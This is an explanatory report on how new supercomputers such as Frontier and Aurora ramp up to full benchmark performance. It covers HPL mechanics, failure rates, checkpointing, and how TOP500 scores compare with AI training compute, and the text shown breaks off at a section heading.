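# How long new supercomputers take to reach full performance, and what that does to forecasts of exascale and AI training compute

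## Peak, benchmark and delivered performance

A supercomputer consists of thousands of smaller computers, called nodes, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one problem together. Its speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, where an operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop (PF) is 10^15 of these operations a second and an exaflop (EF) is 10^18. Five machines on the public rankings have reached at least one exaflop on the standard test: LineShine in China, El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora in the United States, and JUPITER in Germany.

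The speed announced for a new supercomputer is usually its theoretical peak, and the running machine falls short of it. Part of the shortfall is permanent, because no real program keeps every arithmetic circuit busy all the time. The rest comes from faulty components, immature software and nodes that are not yet working, and it shrinks over months or years as engineers fix these problems, a period called the ramp-up. Forecasters who don't separate the two parts may overestimate the machine's performance throughout its life, if they assume the whole shortfall is temporary, or underestimate its performance in its third year, if they assume it is all permanent.

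### The speed on paper

Nameplate performance, or Rpeak, is calculated without running a program. It is the number of operations a chip can complete per clock cycle, multiplied by the number of cycles per second and added up over all the chips. TOP500, the project that has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers since 1993, gives an example in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. An Intel Itanium 2 processor completes four operations per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles a second, so its peak is 6 billion operations a second. *The LINPACK Benchmark* (Dongarra, Luszczek and Petitet, 2002) describes Rpeak as a kind of speed of light for the machine, a limit that the manufacturer guarantees no program will exceed.

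Peak performance depends on which clock speed is used to calculate it, since modern chips change their clock speed with load. TOP500 (2026) uses the advertised clock rate and tells readers to allow for the faster "turbo" rate where a chip has one. This choice matters for the efficiency figures below.

### How HPL measures speed

The measured number, Rmax, comes from High Performance Linpack (HPL), a program that solves a very large system of N linear equations in N unknowns with random coefficients. It uses LU factorization, a computer version of the elimination method taught in school. The program subtracts multiples of one equation from all the others to remove one unknown, then repeats this on the smaller remaining system until the equations form a triangle that it can solve from the bottom up. At each step, it first finds the largest coefficient in the current column and swaps its row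 into place ("partial pivoting"), because dividing by a tiny number would magnify rounding errors.

The operation count follows from this. With n unknowns left, removing one of them means adjusting about n² coefficients, at one multiplication and one subtraction each. Adding up 2n² for every n from N down to 1 gives about (2/3)N³, and the score is

Rmax ≈ (2/3)N³ / run time.

The exact operation count also includes a term that grows only with N², which is negligible at this scale. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* fixes the count in its rules. Entrants may not use Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations, because the formula would then count operations the machine never performed. They also may not compute in low precision and refine the answer afterwards. They may choose any matrix size N, and because larger matrices give better results, they choose one that fills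 most of the memory.

On a real machine HPL handles the unknowns in blocks, and every node holds scattered pieces of the matrix. Chalmers, Kurzak and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing High-Performance Linpack for Exascale Accelerated Architectures*, divide each round of the code they wrote for machines like Frontier into four phases:

- The nodes that hold the next narrow strip of columns factorize it, conferring over every pivot.
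- They broadcast the result to the other nodes.
- All nodes swap rows to match the pivots.
- Each node updates its share of the remaining matrix with one enormous matrix multiplication.

The benchmark score comes mainly from the last phase, in which the graphics processors (GPUs) multiply matrices. GPUs provide over 98% of a Frontier node's peak speed and are very well suited to this work.

An HPL run starts out limited by arithmetic and ends up limited by the network. As the remaining matrix shrinks, the multiplication work per round falls with the square of its size, while the data to broadcast and swap falls only in proportion to its size. *HPL and HPL-MxP at Exascale on Aurora* (Goto, Ibeid and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this crossover, at which Aurora's speed drops.

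### Why the whole machine has to stay up

An exascale HPL run takes hours. Aurora's best run, with N = 28,773,888, reached 1.012 EF, which works out to about 1.6 × 10^22 operations and 4.4 hours. The matrix alone filled about 6.6 million gigabytes. Throughout the run, each node depends on the others for the next strip of columns, and according to Goto and colleagues a single fault can bring down the whole job. Chalmers and colleagues rate HPL highly as a stress test for new hardware because, for an extended period, it draws essentially all the power the system can use.

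The relevant measure of reliability is the mean time between failures (MTBF), the average time between hardware failures anywhere in the system. It gets shorter as a machine gets bigger. If each node failed once every ten years on average, the 9,234 nodes in that Aurora run would have a failure about every nine and a half hours.

If failures strike at random at a steady average rate, the chance that a run of T hours meets none of them is

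exp(−T / MTBF).

The chance that a run of length T finishes without a failure is exp(−T/MTBF), where MTBF is the mean time between failures. The formula comes from dividing the run into very short slices of length dt, each with a 1 − dt/MTBF chance of passing without a failure, and multiplying the chances for all T/dt slices. A 4.4-hour run on a machine with an MTBF of 9.5 hours has a 63% chance of finishing. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024) asked bidders for an average of more than 24 hours between interruptions to a job that fills the entire system. The same run would finish 83% of the time with an MTBF of 24 hours, and 33% of the time with an MTBF of 4 hours.

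An operator stuck at 4 hours has a way out, which is to use less of the machine. Half the nodes suffer half as many failures. They also hold a smaller matrix, so the run takes about 70% as long. Put both into the formula and the odds go from 33% to 68%, for a score roughly half as high. That is a good reason for a first benchmark score to come from part of a machine. (The steady rate is a simplification. Weak components tend to fail early, so a new machine's odds are usually worse than its long-run MTBF implies.)

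### The gap that stays

HPL efficiency is Rmax divided by Rpeak. These are the five exascale machines on the June 2026 list from TOP500:

| Machine | Rmax (PF) | Rpeak (PF) | HPL efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | 1,000.00 | 1,226.28 | 82% |
| LineShine | 2,198.40 | 2,735.82 | 80% |
| Frontier | 1,353.00 | 2,055.72 | 66% |
| El Capitan | 1,809.00 | 2,821.10 | 64% |
| Aurora | 1,012.00 | 1,980.01 | 51% |

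TOP500 (2026) reports that the November edition left the top ten unchanged, so the figures still stand. None of the five is close to 100% of its peak, and none will get there with time. The record holders from 1991 to 2006 that TOP500 tabulates also fell short, and the closest, NEC's SX-3/44, reached 20 of 22 billion operations a second, or 91%. As a practical rule for forecasters, a "two-exaflop" machine will probably settle between 1.0 and 1.6 EF on HPL.

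Efficiencies are less comparable between machines than the table suggests. The Italian energy company Eni owns a smaller machine, HPC6, with the same AMD processors and accelerators as Frontier. HPC6's listed efficiency is 79% and Frontier's is 66%, but their measured speeds per core differ by only 2%. Frontier's listed peak per core is 17% higher, probably because the two entries assume different clock speeds. If so, most of the 13-point difference in efficiency comes from how the peaks were calculated.

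Aurora's 51% efficiency needs a similar correction. Part of the shortfall is deliberate, according to Goto and colleagues, because Rpeak includes the arithmetic speed of the CPUs, which in this run were used to direct the GPUs and factorize strips of the matrix. Another part seems to come from nodes that didn't run the benchmark. The core count on the list is an exact multiple of Aurora's full 10,624 nodes but not of the 9,234 that ran it, so the listed peak very likely covers the full machine, while the score covers only 87% of it. Measured against the peak of the nodes that took part, efficiency would be about 59%.

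HPL is also about the easiest benchmark for a supercomputer to score well on. The HPCG benchmark stresses memory and communication more, as many scientific programs do. LineShine leads that ranking too, with 22 PF, 0.8% of its peak. So even a settled Rmax overstates the performance most users get. Rmax remains the usual measure because nearly every large machine has one and repeated scores for the same machine can be compared.

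### The gap that closes

IBM's ASCI White, which TOP500 lists as the fastest computer on HPL in both 2000 and 2001, is a clear example of the temporary part of the gap between peak and benchmark performance. Its processor count (7,424) and peak (11,136 billion operations a second) were the same in both years, but its score rose from 4,938 billion to 7,226 billion, which raised its efficiency from 44% to 65%. Nobody could have told from the first efficiency figure alone how much of the 56% shortfall was temporary.

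A new supercomputer usually goes through installation, a first HPL run, acceptance, early use and production, in that order. Sources often describe a machine as "up" or "online" without specifying which of these milestones they mean, though the milestones can be many months apart. The last cabinet of Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was installed in October 2021, according to HPCwire's *Ahead of Frontier's Deployment This Year, 1.5-Cabinet Crusher Serves Science* (2022). Its first HPL score came out seven months later, in May 2022. Melesse Vergara (2023), in *Frontier Status and Updates*, dates acceptance to December 2022. Production began in April 2023, when Frontier opened to all of the center's user programs, 18 months after the last cabinet was installed.

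Users sometimes get access to a smaller test system before the full machine has completed that sequence. In March 2022, when Oak Ridge's full machine was not yet available to users, the laboratory already had Crusher, a test system of one and a half cabinets, for early science projects. Small systems also go through the whole process much faster. According to the timeline in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Level-2 Milestone 7907*, a test system for El Capitan arrived on February 22, 2022, passed acceptance on April 29 and opened to a limited group on May 2, ten weeks after it arrived.

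At acceptance, the buyer certifies that the machine meets its contract. Oak Ridge uses four sets of tests, and *A Step Towards the Final Frontier* (Vergara Larrea, Budiardja and colleagues) describes how they were applied to a pair of 800-node weather computers. First, the vendor runs diagnostics and benchmarks. Staff then check that each function works, including by causing failures deliberately, and time the important applications on an otherwise idle system. The last is a stability test, 14 days of simulated normal use during which staff must find the root cause of every failure. If a critical fault appears, they fix it and start the 14 days again. By the same survival formula, if critical faults occur every 14 days on average, each attempt has a 37% chance of succeeding, which makes the acceptance date very hard to predict.

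Other buyers set different acceptance criteria, so "accepted" means somewhat different things at different laboratories. For its Polaris machine, the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility wanted 95% availability, 90% utilization and 24 hours without a job failure caused by the system.

The TOP500 records only the HPL run. The TOP500 (2026) call for entries requires that a system be installed by the cutoff date (November 1 for the November list) and asks for its best Linpack result. It excludes machines assembled just to get on the list and expects a system to be available for use for an extended period, but it doesn't require that the buyer has accepted the system or that any scientist can log in. Owners can submit a better score for a later list. An entry therefore shows that a large enough part of the machine once stayed up for the few hours HPL takes, but it is little evidence of how the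 machine performed over the following month. Measuring how much computing a machine supplied over a year requires adding up its available speed over time, in delivered exaflop-years, which the list doesn't report.

### Why AI capacity is a different number

All of the speeds so far are for 64-bit arithmetic, in which each number has 64 binary digits, or about 16 significant decimal figures. Simulations of supernovas or cancer cells need that precision, according to FORNL, an association of friends of the Oak Ridge laboratory, while machine learning typically needs much less, sometimes 16 bits. Training a neural network involves many small, approximate adjustments, and the rounding errors mostly cancel out. Shorter numbers take up less memory and network traffic, and a chip can fit more of the circuits that multiply them. Current AI chips can use 8-bit numbers, and some can use 4-bit numbers.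 Analysts commonly state the capacity of AI data centers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed at 8 bits.

HPL-MxP, a variant of HPL, shows the size of the difference on the same hardware. It does most of the arithmetic in low precision and then refines the solution to 64-bit accuracy, a method the TOP500 rules forbid for HPL. El Capitan scores 16.7 EF on HPL-MxP, 9.2 times its ordinary HPL score, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The ratio is 11.5 for Aurora, 3.6 for LineShine, which has no GPUs, and 24.4 for CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank.

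Because of that spread, no single factor converts AI capacity into TOP500 exaflops. The ratio depends on how much of each chip its designers devoted to low-precision arithmetic. These scores don't establish the ratio for 8-bit arithmetic either, since at least one run, Aurora's, did most of its work with 16-bit numbers. A headline that an AI data center has many times the exaflops of El Capitan may be comparing 8-bit operations with 64-bit ones.

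A second mismatch is that an H100-equivalent total is a theoretical figure, calculated from the number of chips and their rated performance, while Rmax is measured. Rmax therefore already reflects losses from the network, the shrinking matrix and any nodes out of service that day. Some AI clusters have both figures. Microsoft's Eagle, a cloud system with H100 chips, is seventh on the June 2026 list with an Rmax of 561 PF, 66% of its 64-bit peak. If an AI data center's owner has never submitted an HPL score, only the chip count is available, and it doesn't show the permanent or temporary gap between peak and delivered performance.

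## Frontier: failures, repairs and a score that rose 23 percent

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Frontier, a $600 million machine with AMD processors, for Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). It entered the TOP500 in June 2022 at 1.102 EF, the first machine on the list above one exaflop. Its score reached the current 1.353 EF in November 2024, a rise of 23%, although its listed core count grew by only 4%. ORNL's engineers have also published a lot about what broke along the way, which makes Frontier a useful example of what a ramp-up involves.

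### From the first cabinet to the first exaflop

Frontier was originally due to be installed by July 2021. *The Journey to Frontier*, ORNL's own history of the project, attributes the delay to missing parts. In May 2021 HPE's factory in Wisconsin had three finished cabinets and a list of 150 parts it couldn't find, most of them cheap ones like oscillators and voltage regulators. HPE assigned ten people to the search full-time. The first of the 74 cabinets reached Tennessee on September 24 and the last on October 18, a day after the factory fitted the final oscillator.

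The factory had tested each node briefly, but the whole machine ran together for the first time at Oak Ridge. It has about 60 million parts, and Scott Atchley, the project's chief technical officer, expected one or two in every batch to be bad. The team hoped to deliver the machine in November, then December, then January. By February, Justin Whitt, director of the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which runs Frontier, was telling the laboratory's director that the team would miss the May TOP500 list. About 50 engineers and other experts from three organizations then worked 16-hour shifts, seven days a week. In March, insideHPC's *Oak Ridge* (2022) reported the delay and rumors of trouble with Slingshot, the network that connects the nodes.

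Scores were due on May 13, 2022. By then, the best run had reached 614 PF, faster than any other supercomputer but only 36% of Frontier's listed peak. Replacing processors and adjusting the code had stopped helping.

The clue came from the power readings. Power use in an HPL run normally jumps at the start and tapers off as the remaining matrix shrinks. Frontier's jumped and then dropped suddenly every four minutes, but only when the nodes ran together at full scale. Phil Roth, a performance analyst, plotted how long messages took to process and found that messages from higher-numbered processors took longer. A debugging option in a software library, switched on by default, made each recipient check addresses one by one, starting from zero, until it found the sender's. The average search length grows in proportion to the number of processors, so in a test on one cabinet it would be 74 times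 shorter than on the full machine, and easy to miss.

The team switched the option off. The next run, shortly after 3:30 a.m. on May 26, reached 939.8 PF, 53% more than the best score at the deadline. Then runs began to crash, at first after a few minutes and by that evening after an hour or two. At the 2022 speed, a run with the matrix size that TOP500 lists for Frontier in 2024 would have taken about 2.6 hours. If the machine's mean time between failures (MTBF) was one hour that night, a run of that length would finish about once in 13 tries. Just after 5 a.m. on May 27, a run finished at 1.102 EF. TOP500 announced the result three days later, although the deadline had passed two weeks before.

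If the organizers had held Oak Ridge to the May 13 deadline, Frontier's first listed score would have been 614 PF and its later rise would have been 120%. A first score can depend heavily on the week it is taken, and much of Frontier's ramp-up was over before it first appeared on the list.

### Opening to users, and three new scores

ORNL's *Frontier supercomputer debuts as world's fastest, breaking exascale barrier* (2022) gave the plan as final acceptance and early science later in 2022, followed by full science at the start of 2023. *Frontier: Exploring Exascale* (Atchley, Zimmer and colleagues, 2023) reports that in July 2022, before acceptance, a plasma simulation ran on 9,216 nodes at 4.5 times the speed it had reached on Summit, Oak Ridge's previous machine. Eight research teams tested their programs on the system during this period and, according to ORNL's *Exascale blastoff*, helped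 solve many early software problems. Oak Ridge accepted the machine in December 2022 and opened it to more than 1,200 users in April 2023, three months later than planned.

Frontier's HPL score was the same on the June and November 2022 lists, while its score on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision version of the benchmark, rose from 6.88 EF to 7.94 EF. The next HPL score, 1.194 EF, came from a run for which OLCF published power data dated April 29, 2023, the month Frontier opened to all its users. This was an increase of 8%. TOP500's press release, *Frontier Remains As Sole Exaflop Machine And Retains Top Spot*, puts it at roughly 17%, but misprints the old score as 1.02 EF. The HPL score rose again to 1.206 EF in June 2024 and 1.353 EF in November 2024.

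The table follows the entries on TOP500's *Frontier* page. TOP500 lists the number of cores but not the number of nodes. Each Frontier node has 944 cores (64 in the CPU and 220 in each of four GPUs), and all the listed totals divide exactly by 944.

| List | Nodes | Rmax (PF) | Speed per node (TF) | Power per node (kW) | Billion operations per joule | Rpeak (PF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June and Nov 2022 | 9,248 | 1,102 | 119.2 | 2.28 | 52.2 | 1,685.65 |
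| June and Nov 2023 | 9,216 | 1,194 | 129.6 | 2.46 | 52.6 | 1,679.82 |
| June 2024 | 9,216 | 1,206 | 130.9 | 2.47 | 52.9 | 1,714.81 |
| Nov 2024 onward | 9,604 | 1,353 | 140.9 | 2.56 | 55.0 | 2,055.72 |

A teraflop (TF) is a thousandth of a petaflop.

### Where the 23% came from

The 2024 run used 356 more nodes than the 2022 run. The extra nodes account for at most a fifth of the 251 PF gain, or 42 to 50 PF depending on which year's speed per node is used. The rest came from each node running 18% faster.

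OLCF's *Frontier supercomputer hits new highs in third year of exascale* (2024) reports that crews had added 400 nodes, which the Exascale Computing Project had previously used to develop and test software. Al Geist, the Frontier project director, attributed about half of that year's improvement to them. The list entries suggest closer to a third, because 388 extra nodes at 131 to 141 TF each come to 51 to 55 PF, out of a rise of 147 PF. The extra nodes may also have helped by letting the team leave out slower ones, since HPL runs at the pace of its slowest node and more than 9,800 were installed.

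Speed per node splits further, into the power a node draws and the work it does with each joule. Power per node rose 12% between 2022 and 2024, and operations per joule rose 5%. The three factors multiply to the total:

1.038 (nodes) × 1.123 (power per node) × 1.053 (operations per joule) = 1.228.

So the biggest contribution came from nodes that drew more power. A chip draws more power when its clock runs faster and when it spends less time waiting for data, and the list doesn't include the data to separate the two. In the April 2023 run, speed per node rose 8.7% and power per node 8.0%. Faster clocks alone usually raise power by more than speed, and less waiting alone raises it by less, so the nearly equal rise suggests some of both.

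The step in November 2024 looks different. Speed per node rose 7.7% on only 3.6% more power, so the machine did more work per joule. That fits the other cause OLCF names, better math libraries from HPE and AMD. The HPL-MxP score also rose 66%, from 6.88 EF in May 2022 to 11.4 EF in November 2024, on the same model of GPU and only a few percent more nodes, which suggests that software improved there too. Software written for a new chip has a lot of room to improve, and the mixed-precision code apparently had more room than HPL did.

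The listed peak also changed, for reasons unrelated to repairs. Rpeak per node rose 17%, from 182 to 214 TF, though the GPUs were the same. Each GPU can complete 28,160 operations per clock cycle at 64 bits, so the first figure implies a clock of about 1.6 GHz and the second about 1.9 GHz. *Frontier Overview* (Papatheodore, 2023), a set of lecture slides from July 2023, already gave the higher peak of 2.0 EF while the TOP500 listed 1.68 EF. In the June 2024 entry, Rpeak matches 9,408 nodes at the old clock, but the core count covers 9,216.

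This makes HPL efficiency a poor guide to Frontier's progress. It was 65% in 2022, 71% in 2023 and 66% from November 2024, so anyone following that ratio alone would conclude that almost nothing had improved. Calculated with the 2022 clock speed, the 2024 efficiency would be 77%, close to the 79% of HPC6, Eni's smaller machine with the same chips. Most of the difference between the two machines' listed efficiencies therefore probably comes from the clock speeds used to calculate their peaks. About 12 points of the 35-point shortfall in Frontier's 2022 entry closed, and the rest was permanent.

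Frontier's GPUs can exceed their quoted peak in some calculations. Each MI250X GPU consists of two chips, each with a quoted 64-bit peak of 23.95 TF. Atchley and colleagues measured 33.8 TF on one chip in a matrix multiplication test, because the software could use special matrix circuits that the quoted peak leaves out. According to The Next Platform, the 2022 HPL run did not use those circuits.

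OLCF's *Early Frontier users seize exascale advantage, grapple with grand scientific challenges* (2023) reported that in May 2023 Oak Ridge's engineers thought Frontier could ultimately pass 1.4 EF. The machine has since gained about 400 nodes but has not reached 1.4 EF, and its score has stayed at 1.353 EF since November 2024.

### The search for defective parts

A good HPL score requires the machine to stay up for two or three hours. Making Frontier reliable enough for users took much longer, and most of the systematic work on reliability came after the record. *Multi-stage Approach for Identifying Defective Hardware in Frontier*, by Hagerty, Warner and Webb, describes three campaigns that ran from September 2022 until at least April 2024, almost two years after the first exaflop run.

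The first campaign lasted from September 2022 to January 2023 and used LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. The team chose it because it had triggered more hardware failures than most programs in earlier tests and because it fills most of each GPU's memory. When a large job failed, they ran smaller and smaller jobs on the suspect nodes until they had isolated a single bad part. In all, they ran 244 jobs and repaired 19 hardware defects.

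They also tried to reduce GPU failures by changing the GPUs' settings. In 144 jobs on between 1,728 and 9,261 nodes, they compared the normal power limit of 560 watts per GPU with a limit of 500 watts and found no substantial difference. They then raised the voltage of the memory controller and ran 50 one-hour jobs on 4,096 nodes at each of two memory speeds. Seventeen jobs failed at normal speed and 11 at two-thirds speed, a difference that could easily be chance with so few jobs. If a third of one-hour jobs fail on 4,096 nodes, the MTBF is about 2.4 hours for those nodes and would be about one hour for all 9,408.

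The second campaign ran from June 2023 to January 2024, when Frontier was already in production. It used HACC, a program that simulates the evolution of the universe, in jobs of 75 to 90 minutes. The team counted the LAMMPS runs as phase 1, so the HACC phases start at 2.

| Phase | Jobs | Nodes per job | Power faults | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57 | 4,000–9,072 | 20 | 36 |
| 3 | 66 | 2,500–7,500 | 10 | 21 |
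| 4 | 78 | 2,500 | 5 | 19 |
| 5 | 19 | 7,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 70 | 2,500 | 5 | 16 |

Power faults caused more than half of the failures in phase 2. The team traced them to one part and began replacing it across the machine during the study. Hagerty and colleagues report that power faults had dropped 75% by phase 4, from 20 to 5.

That number probably overstates the effect of the repair, because the jobs in phase 4 were smaller and fewer nodes had the chance to fail. If each node in each job counts as one exposure, phase 2 had between 228,000 and 517,000 exposures and phase 4 had 195,000. Power faults per exposure then dropped by between a third and 70%, still a large effect from replacing one part.

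Phases 4 and 6 are easier to compare because both used 2,500 nodes. The failure rate hardly changed, from 19 of 78 jobs to 16 of 70, but the causes did. Network failures rose from none to eight, while miscellaneous ones, mostly file system errors and unexplained failures, fell from 13 to one. Hagerty and colleagues describe "seasons" in which one kind of failure dominates for a month or so until someone finds the cause. They add that their own work partly creates this pattern, because engineers who look for one kind of fault find more of it.

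At any time the team also had up to two "bad actors", nodes that failed in obscure ways and did not fit any season. One identified in January 2024 failed only the multi-process version of a single test, about 10% of the time. The system log did not show which part was faulty. In such cases technicians have to move components one at a time into a healthy node until the fault moves with one of them.

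The third campaign has tested nodes individually since November 2022. Its jobs run on nodes that are idle while the scheduler gathers enough of them for a large user job, so they take almost no computing time from users. By April 2024 they had completed nearly 6 million tests. In the last six months of that period, excluding one test with a suspected software bug, 451 tests failed on 99 nodes, about 1% of the machine. Twelve of the cases were uncorrectable memory errors. Another 11 were numerical instabilities, and the team promptly took those nodes out of service.

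A quicker version of the screening didn't work. From April 2023 the system checked any node that had gone a week without a test, using runs that took less than a minute, compared with 24 minutes for the idle-time version. In the last six months of data, 39,437 quick checks found no failures, while the longer LAMMPS test caught one in about every 14,600 runs. The quick checks also kept taking large groups of nodes away from users, and Oak Ridge dropped them in December 2023.

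### How much capacity failures cost

By 2024 there was enough production data to estimate the effect of the remaining failures. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (Graziani, Lusch and Messer, August 2026) estimated from node failure logs that Frontier had 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ failures per node-hour, or one every 50,000 node-hours. With all 9,408 nodes busy, that is one failure every 5.3 hours.

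Programs protect themselves by saving their state at intervals (checkpointing) so that they can resume after a crash. Saving often wastes time on writing files, and saving rarely means losing more work in each crash. Suppose a save costs *s* node-hours, the program saves after every *u* node-hours of work, and failures occur at a rate *R* per node-hour. Writing files then costs a fraction *s*/*u* of the work. A failure loses half an interval on average, which costs *Ru*/2. The sum is smallest when

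*u* = √(2*s*/*R*).

Graziani and colleagues put *s* at 37 node-hours for a job on 2,000 nodes. The best interval between saves is then about 1,925 node-hours, or about an hour for a job of that size.

They applied this method to the sizes and lengths of 331,640 jobs from 2024. If every user saved checkpoints at the best interval, 95.7% of Frontier's capacity would be left for science. Lost work would take 2.8%, writing checkpoints 1.2% and restarting 0.3%. With no protective checkpoints, 91.4% would be left. The estimate is probably a little high because it leaves out failures that involve the network as a whole, jobs that hang without crashing, and the time nodes spend waiting for repair. The HACC jobs on 2,500 nodes, which did run into network and file system errors, failed about four times as often per node-hour.

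Graziani and colleagues also ran the model at higher failure rates to imitate a machine early in its life. At 10⁻⁴ failures per node-hour, about the rate for LAMMPS jobs at normal memory speed, the share left for science drops to 90.9%. Going from there to the 2024 rate adds about 5% to the usable capacity. The gain for an average user was probably smaller, since LAMMPS failed more than most programs. Both gains are well below the 23% rise in the benchmark score, and they add to that rise because Rmax comes from a run that happened to finish.

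ASCI White, the IBM machine whose benchmark score jumped between the 2000 and 2001 lists, has a longer reliability record. *Failure Data Analysis of HPC Systems* (Lu, 2013) cites Seager's finding that the machine's mean time between failures rose steadily from as little as 5 hours in January 2001 to 40 hours in February 2003. A five-hour job's chance of finishing would have risen from 37% to 88%. Disks and other storage hardware were the main known source of hardware trouble. Some faulty processors passed every standard diagnostic and gave wrong numbers only in real programs, much like Frontier's bad actors.

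Frontier hasn't improved nearly as much, as far as the available figures can be compared. In 2023 Atchley and colleagues wrote that its time between failures was not much better than four hours, with memory and power supplies as leading causes. They hoped to reach 8 to 12 hours eventually. The 2024 data imply 5.3 hours, a small improvement.

### Alarm in the press, calm at the laboratory

In October 2022, five months after the record, Whitt told insideHPC that the mean time between failures on a system of Frontier's size "is hours, it's not days". Tom's Hardware's *World's Fastest Supercomputer Can't Run a Day Without Failure* turned this into a story of hardware problems keeping users off the machine, and blamed AMD's GPUs and the Slingshot network in its subheading.

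Whitt's account, in insideHPC's *Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge*, was much calmer. He described the faults as early-life problems of the kind Oak Ridge had seen on earlier machines. They were spread across many types of parts, and the GPUs caused fewer than half of them. He said a full day without a system failure "would be outstanding", but the goal was hours between failures, and Frontier was close to that. Bob Sorensen of the analyst firm Hyperion Research made a similar point in insideHPC's *Getting to Exascale Day 2022 with an Exascale System Wasn't Easy* (2022), saying that anyone who builds with new chips and a new network should expect some hiccups.

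The headline was accurate, and at the 2024 failure rate it would still have been accurate two years later. A job that filled Frontier for 24 hours would have had about a 1% chance of finishing without a failure. But users could still get about 95% of the machine's capacity by saving their work, so that chance is a poor measure of its usefulness. Failures every few hours weren't new. Lu reports that ASCI Q, a large machine of the early 2000s, averaged 6.5 hours between interruptions, and that Lemieux, a machine at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center, averaged 9.7 hours.

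Whitt was only partly right about the causes. He wanted to be sure that the failures showed no worrying pattern, but the HACC study later found one in the part that caused the power faults. Hagerty and colleagues also conclude that Frontier's hardware fails more often than Summit's did, so "nothing too out of the ordinary" was a bit generous. However, Atchley and colleagues found that uncorrectable memory errors were in line with Summit's after allowing for Frontier's larger memory. Whitt was also too optimistic about the schedule. In October he said that Frontier was on track to be ready for its user programs on January 1, 2023, but it opened to them in April.

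## Aurora: first scores from part of the machine

Intel built Aurora at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois with HPE, which also built Frontier. Aurora entered the TOP500 in November 2023 with 585 PF, from a run on about half of its nodes. Six months later, a run on 87% of the nodes reached 1.012 EF, which is still its score. Almost all of the increase came from having more nodes working, whereas Frontier's score rose mostly because each node got faster.

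### From the first contract to the last blade

In April 2015, the U.S. Department of Energy committed $200 million to Aurora, which was due to open to scientists in 2018, UChicago News reported. Intel, the prime contractor, promised a peak of 180 petaflops. The design depended on Knights Hill, a planned Xeon Phi chip that Intel cancelled in 2017. According to Data Center Dynamics, the partners then extended the contract by three years and raised the target to one exaflop. The department's budget request, quoted in WikiChip Fuse's *Intel axes Knights Hill, plans a new microarchitecture for exascale*, called for a new architecture particularly well suited to machine learning.

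In March 2019 the U.S. Department of Energy announced the new version, at a cost of over $500 million, for delivery in 2021. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs the machine, described the goal as a "sustained performance of one exaflops". The 2015 target was for peak speed, so the increase was larger than a direct comparison of the two targets would show.

Problems with Intel's 7-nanometer manufacturing process delayed the machine again in 2020 (Tom's Hardware, *US Government's Aurora Supercomputer Delayed Due to Intel’s 7nm Setback*), and the graphics processor, code-named Ponte Vecchio, was late. According to HPCwire (2023), delivery slipped from 2021 to 2022 and then to 2023. Technicians had to install the CPUs twice, first a version without built-in high-bandwidth memory and then the version with it. They installed the last of the 10,624 blades, each a single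 node, in June 2023. By then the advertised peak was more than two exaflops.

### Half the machine, then most of it

In October 2023, two weeks before a TOP500 deadline, insideHPC (2023) interviewed two of the project's leaders. Several hundred people were working long hours on the machine. Ti Leggett, ALCF's deputy project director, said they were still fixing connections between nodes and were enlarging the HPL runs in steps, sometimes "two steps forward one step back". Manoher Bommena of Intel said the chips and blades had passed their own tests and the remaining work was on the network. Susan Coghlan, ALCF's project director for Aurora, described faults that "only rear their heads when you start approaching full-scale operations".

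The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF, 2023) called the November score a partial result. The table compares it with the May 2024 score. The node counts come from ALCF and Goto and colleagues, and the other data come from TOP500's *Highlights* (2023, 2024).

| | November 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the run | 5,439 | 9,234 |
| Share of all nodes | 51% | 87% |
| Rmax (PF) | 585 | 1,012 |
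| Speed per node (TF) | 107.6 | 109.6 |
| Power (MW) | 24.7 | 38.7 |
| Billion operations per joule | 23.7 | 26.2 |
| Rpeak (PF) | 1,059 | 1,980 |
| Listed HPL efficiency | 55% | 51% |

The score rose 73%, while the number of nodes rose 70% and the speed per node rose 1.8%. The 3,795 extra nodes account for 96% or 97% of the gain, depending on which run's speed per node is used.

Six months of tuning did achieve something. A larger run usually loses more time to the network, but the second run kept the same speed per node on 70% more nodes. Goto and colleagues measured 139 TF on a single node running HPL alone. Nodes in the first big run averaged 77.3% of that speed, and those in the second averaged 78.8%.

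Aurora's listed HPL efficiency fell from 2023 to 2024 because the 2023 entry counted only the peak of the nodes that ran, while the 2024 entry also included nodes that did not run. With the 2024 peak per node (186 TF) applied to the nodes used in each run, efficiency rose from 58% to 59%.

### Inside the record run

The 1.012 EF run used 55,404 processes, one per GPU, arranged in a grid of 162 rows and 342 columns. HPL worked through the matrix's 28.8 million columns in strips of 384, so the 4.4-hour run took 74,932 rounds, averaging about a fifth of a second each.

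In each round, Aurora's GPUs do the matrix multiplication and its CPUs do the rest. These jobs overlap, so Goto and colleagues model the time for a round as that of the slowest one:

round time ≈ max(multiplication, factorization + broadcast, row swaps).

Multiplication sets the pace while the remaining matrix is wide, and the swaps take over once its width drops below some value *n*\*.

Goto and colleagues' timings match this model, and row swapping was the phase that came to take longer than multiplication. Earlier studies of Frontier had identified the factorization of the strips instead. The difference may be due to the machines' wiring. Frontier's network cards attach to the GPUs, while Aurora's attach to the CPUs, so rows being swapped on Aurora have to pass through the CPUs' memory.

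The crossover probably explains only a small part of the 21% that each node lost compared with running alone. Adding up the model's rounds, the swaps lengthen the run by a fraction

½ (*n*\*/*N*)³

over a run limited only by multiplication. If the swaps took over when the matrix had shrunk to half its width, the run would be about 6% longer. A 21% loss of speed makes a run 27% longer, which would require a crossover at 81% of the original width, with more than half of the arithmetic still to do. That is hard to square with a run that multiplication dominated early on. The model is rough, and Goto and colleagues don't use it to predict run times. They list uneven loads and the different problem sizes as other possible causes of the loss, along with the network.

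### When one process is late

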